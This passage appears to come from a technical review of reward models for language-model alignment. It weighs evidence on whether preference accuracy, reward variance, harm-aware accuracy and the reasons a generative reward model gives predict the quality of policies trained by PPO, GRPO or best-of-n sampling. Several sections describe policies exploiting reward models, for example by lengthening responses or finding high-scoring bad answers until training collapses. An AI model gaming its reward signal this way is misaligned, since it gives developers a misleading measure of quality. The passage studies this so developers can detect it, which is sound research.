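General benchmarks mix many kinds of prompts, most of which are irrelevant to any particular task. Wen's team tested how much this matters by splitting RewardBench into five categories. A reward model's accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the mathematics answers it selected in best-of-n sampling. Accuracy on chat, code or safety correlated much less with the quality of those answers, at between 0.24 and 0.34. The pattern for code tasks was similar but weaker.

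With PPO, the advantage disappeared for mathematics, and the correlation between accuracy on mathematics and the outcome was only 0.15. Wen's team suggests that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because one policy trained on all of them. A policy trained on a single task would have less of this interference, so a developer might find that accuracy predicts the outcome better than it did for Wen's team.

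The correlation between reward accuracy and policy quality also depended somewhat on the exact wording of the test prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o either reword the prompts in the accuracy test or replace them with new ones of the same kind, but the policies still answered the original prompts. For PPO, the correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose. Best-of-n sampling was less sensitive to rewording.

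*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a larger test of the same idea for ten cultures, each with its own language. The benchmark has 8,576 prompts about common knowledge, values, safety and figures of speech. Strong language models wrote the correct responses using reference material about the right culture, while models given material about the wrong culture wrote the incorrect ones. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model has to choose one of four responses.

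The team then trained the same Tulu 8B model with GRPO against 17 reward models, which differed in starting model, training data and settings, and tested the policies on three existing benchmarks of cultural knowledge. In a linear fit, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality (r² above 0.6). Scores on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark that translates RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models showed the same pattern.

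This is the best evidence that a targeted test predicts policy quality better than a general one, and it comes from both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. It doesn't quite isolate the effect of subject matter, because CARB might also be a better-made test. It uses four responses per prompt and mostly prompts about the cultures themselves, whereas M-RewardBench uses two responses and relies on translated prompts. GPT-4o also helped to write CARB's prompts and graded the policies on two of the three benchmarks, which could increase the agreement between CARB scores and those results.

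Zhang and colleagues also found that most reward models scored these responses more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on cultural content. A targeted benchmark can therefore predict results on similar benchmarks even when the reward models rely on shortcuts. A developer should check that the final test, which ideally uses human judges, doesn't reward the same shortcuts.

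### Two results that limit the advantage

A targeted test does not always predict policy quality well. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of good responses in which only one meets a particular user's stated wishes. They used six public reward models to train a 500-million-parameter policy and had a 32-billion-parameter language model check whether the policy's answers met those wishes. Accuracy on their benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with those of PPO. Two earlier personalisation benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

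The paper treats this as strong evidence for the new benchmark, but six reward models are far too few to support that claim. Two random orderings of six items have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence intervals show how precisely the team measured each reward model's accuracy over roughly a thousand pairs, but they don't account for the small number of reward models.

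Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, provide stronger evidence against relying on accuracy. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and used another reward model as the gold reward. Even when they measured accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set, its rank correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 for all four policies and was negative in some settings. Accuracy measured on RewardBench 2 gave similar results.

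With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8. But the results were similar with a second set of prompts, with a different gold reward model and with GPT as the judge. They are also in line with *R-Align* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 for generative reward models.

The contrast with CARB may come from the kind of knowledge involved. A test on Thai customs will separate reward models that have learned a good deal about them from those that haven't. Shang and colleagues used general requests, which every competent reward model has learned to judge, so the remaining differences between such models may lie in something other than how often they pick the better response. If so, accuracy on task prompts should be most informative for specialised tasks, where general reward models differ most. Developers are also most likely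 to adapt a reward model for these tasks.

### Which responses to include in the test

Wen's team found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses written by the policy's starting model. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy on those responses had a correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for RewardBench's original mix of responses. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively. These results don't undermine the advice to collect training comparisons on responses like the policy's, because the reward models differed only in random label noise, which affects all kinds of responses alike.

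The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen's team attributes this difference to how far each method moves the policy. A policy trained with PPO soon produces mostly good responses, so a reward model that only recognises bad ones can't improve it further. If a developer removed all the close comparisons between good responses from a test set, it would lack the pairs that matter most for reinforcement learning.

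Accuracy correlated slightly better with policy quality when the team computed it over all the pairs among five responses to each prompt instead of one pair. The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. But people have to make more comparisons to rank five responses. With simulated annotators and a fixed number of comparisons, extra responses still helped somewhat with best-of-n sampling but gave no significant advantage with PPO. A developer with a small budget therefore loses little predictive power by labelling one pair for each of many prompts.

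Calibration, which is whether the margins imply realistic probabilities, did not work as a replacement for accuracy. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO.

### Larger reward models

The size of the reward model may predict policy quality better than small differences in accuracy do. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models, compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all trained on the same 82,000 comparisons. Their RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2.

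The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy after ArenaHard scores were corrected for style. That policy also scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition than the one trained against the smallest reward model, while results on code differed by less than 1 point.

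The policy trained with the smallest reward model looked much better before style correction than after. Its responses grew longer during training, and the reward model apparently scored the added length as quality. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. A 3-point difference on RewardBench would not have led anyone to expect this. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a low RewardBench score usually meant a poor policy, but the highest score did not always mean the best one. It suggests that most good reward models may now score too close to the top of the benchmark to be distinguished by it.

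The larger reward models in this experiment were also more accurate, so the results can't show whether size or accuracy improved the policies. The larger models also made training more stable. The smaller ones needed a KL penalty and limits on extreme rewards to keep training from collapsing, while the largest needed neither.

Even the 72-billion-parameter reward model made policies worse at following exact instructions. Training two 8-billion-parameter models against it raised their ArenaHard scores by 18 and 20 points, but lowered their scores by about 21 points on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. The team attributes the drop to the reward model favouring qualities people generally like, even where these conflicted with the instruction. A reward model with an excellent general score could therefore produce a worse policy for a task that depends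 on strict formats.

Policy training also often became unstable or collapsed when the team used kinds of prompts that the reward model had not learned from. They ended up using only prompts from the reward model's training data and leaving out mathematics, because including it had lowered the mathematics competition score by 2 points. Adaptation instead addresses this mismatch by training the reward model on the prompts that the policy will train on.

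### Did any of the experiments vary adaptation?

None of these teams took a general reward model, adapted it to a task in several ways and trained a policy against each version. Zhang's, Ma's and Shang's teams compared finished reward models that differed in many respects at once. Ma's team also fine-tuned some reward models for personal preferences, but left them out of the policy experiments. Wen's team varied the labels and the amount of data, Chen's team varied training time, and Nvidia's team varied model size. These three teams all started from language models that had not yet been trained to score responses.

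The closest test of adaptation is a comparison within the RewardBench 2 results. Three of the reward models started from the same Tulu model and were trained on Skywork data. Policies trained against the two that used only Skywork data scored 57.0 and 58.5. The third was also trained on Tulu data, which had the same prompts as policy training, and its policy scored 60.4. On the benchmark itself, the three reward models scored 66.7, 65.6 and 67.9. Comparisons on the policy's training prompts therefore seem to have improved the policy by 2 or 3 points while barely changing the reward model's benchmark score.

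A developer would hope for the same result from adaptation, though the parallel is loose. The third reward model learned from both sets at once, whereas adaptation uses them one after the other, and the Tulu set is about a hundred times the size of a typical task set. The Tulu set also includes responses from the policy's own starting model, so the benefit may come as much from familiar responses as from familiar prompts.

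The *WorldPM* and LRHP experiments varied one part of the process and trained policies, but each compared too few reward models to estimate how strongly reward accuracy correlates with policy quality.

Accuracy on held-out task comparisons is still the best first filter for choosing a reward model. It should count for more than a general benchmark score, which is mainly useful for spotting a model that adaptation has broken. A developer should treat two candidates as tied if their accuracy on the task comparisons differs by only a point or two.

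She could then use each remaining candidate to select the best of the same 16 responses to each of a few hundred task prompts, and have people compare the selections wherever they differ. This costs far less than training several policies. But the Llama reward models in RewardBench 2 would have won this comparison and then failed in PPO, so it is still worth training a policy briefly with each finalist and having people judge the results.

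## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Two reward models can each order 74% of held-out task comparisons correctly and still train very different policies, because preference accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which pairs are in the wrong order, or why the model scores one response higher. Adapting a reward model to a small task set could change all three without changing accuracy much.

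### Scores that are too close together

A policy might give three responses to a prompt equally often, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, so it ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly.

The second model's scores are much more spread out. Reward variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. It is 0.00007 for the first model and 0.20 for the second.

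PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which follow the slope of the expected score. In the simplest case, the policy stores one number (a logit) for each response, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Each step changes the logit in proportion to

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

For the best response, this is about 0.003 with the first reward model and 0.21 with the second. Counting all three responses, training against the less accurate model initially raises the true value 45 times as fast.

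Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. If V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, then the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's network, but not on the reward model's accuracy. The limit applies to both true quality and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the slope is nearly flat, and the proof shows it can't steepen quickly during training. The theorem covers ordinary language models but assumes exact slopes and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the slope from samples.

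A second theorem uses the simpler policy with one logit per response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it as slowly as you like, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but trains it quickly, because it scores one very good response far above everything else. Both reward models are extreme constructions, so the theorem doesn't show that such cases are common.

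Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. This might help explain why some reward models in the *RewardBench 2* experiments picked good responses but trained poor policies with PPO.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy gives, so the same reward model can suit one policy and not another.

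Suppose a reward model gives excellent summaries a score of 1 and all others 0. If a policy writes excellent summaries with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a strong policy that writes them half the time, and about 0.001 for a weak policy that writes one in a thousand. Suppose a second reward model gives readable summaries 1 and unreadable ones 0. If half of the weak policy's summaries are readable, its variance is 0.25. The strong policy's summaries are nearly all readable, so its variance is close to zero. The weak policy will learn faster from the second reward model and the strong policy from the first.

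Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even between policies that start with the same average quality. A developer who switches to a stronger starting policy may therefore need a different reward model, even if the task hasn't changed.

### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its labels. The models differed in the share of training prompts whose comparisons used responses from the policy's starting model. The other prompts kept their original responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset.

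They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half the policy-training prompts, which preserved every ranking. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each of the six with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own responses correctly. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even raised the gold reward more than the gold model did. With longer training, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the trained models and could start to fall. High variance made learning faster, but accuracy still affected how far training could safely go.

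Early in training, reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gain in gold reward, compared with −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83. But these figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. In three variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance was 0.43, 0.60 and 0.09. The lowest figure came from a setting where the five trained models had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results.

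The team also trained several policies against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in gold reward for two of the policies, first with RLOO and then with GRPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 / 0.067 | 0.124 / 0.159 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 / 0.131 | 0.105 / 0.150 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 / 0.101 | 0.097 / 0.139 |
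| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 / 0.080 | 0.101 / 0.140 |

With GRPO, the reward model that worked best for Llama was the worst for Pythia. This supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but it doesn't show that variance is the reason. For Pythia, the best reward model had the lowest variance of the four. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for both policies, but it was the least accurate on their responses, so training raised its own score a lot but the gold reward only a little.

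### Does normalising within a prompt solve the problem?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which should remove the simplest form of the problem. In the example with three responses, the accurate model's advantages become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as if its scores were 0, 0.5 and 1. The inaccurate model's advantages become −0.59, −0.82 and 1.41. After this division, training against the accurate model raises the true value about 22% faster than training against the inaccurate one.

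GRPO would also undo the multiplication by 0.001 in Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate model, though they did not test this. Their main experiments normalised each reward model's scores over all prompts together, and one constant for the whole dataset can't restore the signal on the half of the prompts where it was missing.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant did not change the overall pattern in preliminary tests. When the true slope is nearly flat, sampling noise can dominate the estimate of the slope, and larger scores amplify that noise too. Dividing by a small standard deviation in GRPO carries a similar risk, because if the gaps between scores are mostly error, the division turns that error into full-sized advantages.

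Normalising also can't create a difference that isn't in the sample. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it. If a generative reward model returns only a win or a loss, a prompt on which every response wins gives no signal.

So low variance is probably a smaller problem with GRPO than with RLOO or PPO, but reward models also differ in other ways that matter. The GRPO runs in the table sampled two responses per prompt, so the size of the gap between the two responses' scores didn't affect the advantages, but the choice of reward model still made a large difference for Pythia.

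### How adaptation could change the spread

Adaptation can widen or narrow all the margins at once, but normalising largely removes that effect. A more serious risk is that the adapted model learns to separate the responses in the comparisons while giving the policy's own responses nearly equal scores. This could happen if the comparisons pair answers from strong models with answers from weak ones, and the policy's answers all fall in between.

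The five trained reward models give some evidence on how to avoid this. The model trained without comparisons of the policy's own responses had a reward variance of 0.31 and was 59% accurate on those responses. The model trained only on such comparisons had a variance of 0.63 and was 66% accurate on them, but its accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses was 63%, compared with 76% for the first model. A third model, which used the policy's responses for three-quarters of the prompts, kept most of both benefits. Its variance was 0.62, and it was 66% accurate on the policy's responses and 73% accurate on UltraFeedback's. These models started from a language model and trained on about 33,000 comparisons. It is untested whether a thousand comparisons would change a general reward model in the same way.

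A developer can measure reward variance without new labels. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and standardised all 5,000 scores together, so the average variance within a prompt is the share of total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. If that share is 0.31, the other 69% comes from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing a response.

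She should do this for both the general and the adapted model, and look for individual prompts with almost no spread, since an average can hide them. If the spread has fallen on many prompts, people can compare a few of the responses there to check whether they are equally good, in which case similar scores are correct.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The spread of the scores doesn't show which responses the reward model gets wrong. Shang and colleagues analyse how individual errors affect policy-gradient training for a simplified policy, with a single prompt and exact gradients.

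The most familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad response, which the policy then learns to give. A middling score can also do harm if the policy already gives the bad response often. Training can reinforce that response even when better ones score higher, as long as it scores above the policy's average, because its high probability multiplies its advantage.

An error in a response's score is usually harmless if the score is below the policy's average, because training makes the response less likely whether its score is slightly or far too low. The error does harm if the response is excellent, because the policy should be learning to give it.

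Errors on very rare responses can also be harmless, because the less probable a response is, the less it affects training. In the earlier example, a reward model's error made a one-in-10,000 response common, but that example described the best policy for a given score and penalty, which training approaches only if it runs long enough. The theorem on rare responses covers a fixed amount of training, and its threshold for a safely small probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a developer can't assume that an error will stay harmless throughout a long run.

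Some errors can even help. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad responses, each with a reward of −1, share the rest. The policy's average reward is 0, so at the start the logits change in proportion to

best response: 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05

mediocre response: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.4

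The mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast, and the best response becomes less likely. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, and then learns very slowly because its responses hardly differ.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average score becomes −0.9. The changes are then 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 for the best response and 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves straight towards the best response. Initial reward variance can't explain this advantage, because it is lower with the wrong scores (0.19) than with the correct ones (0.82). With the correct scores, the variance collapses during training.

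The benefit of giving mediocre responses low scores depends on how they are related to good ones. If the two have a lot in common, learning to produce the mediocre response can be a useful step towards the good one. For instance, a policy may learn to write clear but incomplete summaries before it learns to write clear and complete ones. Deliberately giving mediocre responses low scores would be unwise without testing the effect.

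Shang and colleagues tested a related choice, whether to give partial credit, by training language models with GRPO to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for satisfying only one could lead the policy to learn the easy constraint and ignore the other, so the stalling effect occurs in real language models. Giving credit only for satisfying both avoided this in about half of the runs in one setting, but in the rest the policy learned neither.

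### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to modify preference accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

score of rejected response < max(score of preferred response, policy's average score for the prompt)

They estimate the average from ten responses sampled from the policy. Suppose it is 0.6, and the reward model scores the preferred response 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response still scores below average, so training would discourage it. If the rejected response scored 0.7, both measures would count an error. However, harm-aware accuracy counts the original comparison as correct even if the preferred response was excellent and its score of 0.3 would train the policy to avoid it.

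The team compared the two measures using the 13 reward models and four policies from the previous section. The table shows approximate rank correlations with the gain in gold reward, calculated from the published results.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
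| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies, but it was still a weak guide, and some of the improvement could be chance because only 13 reward models were tested. The two measures gave nearly identical results for Qwen. The Qwen policy had no instruction training, so its average score was probably too low for many errors to be excused under the new rule. Giving more weight to comparisons between responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

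Neither measure predicted the worst failure, either. The reward models InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal ordinary accuracy (82.8% and 82.6%) and, for the smaller Llama policy, nearly equal harm-aware accuracy (85.0% and 85.2%). Yet training that policy against the InternLM model lowered its gold reward by 1.95, while training it against the Skywork model raised it by 0.39. For OLMo, the InternLM model was slightly better. The most likely explanation is that the Llama policy found high-scoring bad responses of a kind missing from the test comparisons, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

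None of this work adapted a reward model and tracked its harmful errors, so we can only infer how a small set of task comparisons affects them. Comparisons of responses the policy often gives should correct the errors that matter most early in training. Comparisons of other models' responses may raise accuracy without correcting those errors. Forgetting during adaptation could also create new harmful errors, such as scoring short, empty answers above the policy's average score.

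A developer can calculate harm-aware accuracy from her existing test labels and ten policy responses per prompt. She can then read the comparisons that still count as errors. To find overrated responses missing from her test set, she could have people compare the policy's highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one from the same ten. If people don't usually prefer the high-scoring response, training is likely to push the policy in the wrong direction.

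### The right choice for the wrong reason

A reward model can also rank the right response higher for the wrong reason. If it scores a sympathetic answer higher because the answer uses bullet points, the policy may learn to use bullet points instead of being sympathetic. Generative reward models that write out their reasoning make it easier to check the reasons behind a score.

*R-Align* compares two reward models with similar accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on a third benchmark. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

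The researchers checked the two models' reasoning against a reference explanation for each comparison. For HelpSteer3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro merged the human annotators' comments into one explanation. The other benchmarks had only labels, so Gemini wrote an explanation of why the labeled winner was better.

Gemini then compared the reward model's reasoning with the reference. It identified the factors that decided the comparison, checked whether the reward model's reasoning included them, and marked the reasoning correct or incorrect. If the reference listed a calculation error as the reason an answer lost, Gemini would mark as incorrect a complaint about that answer's tone or a vague remark that the other answer was more detailed.

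By this test, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices on HelpSteer3 had the wrong reason, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's rate was also higher on RewardBench 2 (36.7% against 20.1%) and on the third benchmark (62.4% against 36.9%). The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that bad reasoning caused the collapse.

The check is reasonable but imperfect. Gemini's verdicts agreed well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect), but the test had only 53 cases. There can also be more than one good reason for a preference, and a reason written after the winner is known may not be the original labeller's.

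### Training on the reasons

A training experiment in *R-Align* gives better evidence that a reward model's reasons matter. *R-Align* trained two Qwen reward models by reinforcement learning in two ways. One gave a reward of 1 for every correct choice. The other gave it only if the choice was correct and the model's reasoning matched the reference, as checked by GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper open model. The same policy was then trained against each reward model. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 over eight benchmarks.

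| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Correct choices with the wrong reason (%) | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
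| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Checking the reasons improved the final policy by a little over 2 points at both sizes, compared with training on labels alone. Most of the gain was on open-ended chat. With the smaller reward model, the policy's score for following exact instructions fell from 30.3 to 26.9. The reference reasons carry more information than the labels, so part of the benefit may come from learning from a stronger model.

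The paper reports that the share of comparisons with both the right choice and the right reason correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, far more strongly than accuracy did. That gap depends heavily on the collapsed policy. Among the six reward models in the table, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.90 for the stricter measure and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Small changes in the stricter measure also did not reliably predict policy quality. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on labels alone lowered its score on that measure from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy was slightly better.

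Training the same 14-billion-parameter model on labels raised its accuracy but made its reasons worse, and adaptation could go wrong in this way too. The risk may be greater with a small task set, because a superficial feature can easily match most of the labels by chance. This is an inference, since the experiment used large, general datasets.

To check for this, a developer could ask labellers to explain their choice in a sentence on about a hundred test comparisons, then have people judge whether the reward model's written reasons match, before and after adaptation. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so the developer can instead edit the responses and see how the scores change. If the labeller preferred a summary because the other one had a wrong date, correcting the date should shrink the gap between the two scores, and adding bullet points to either summary should barely change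 it.
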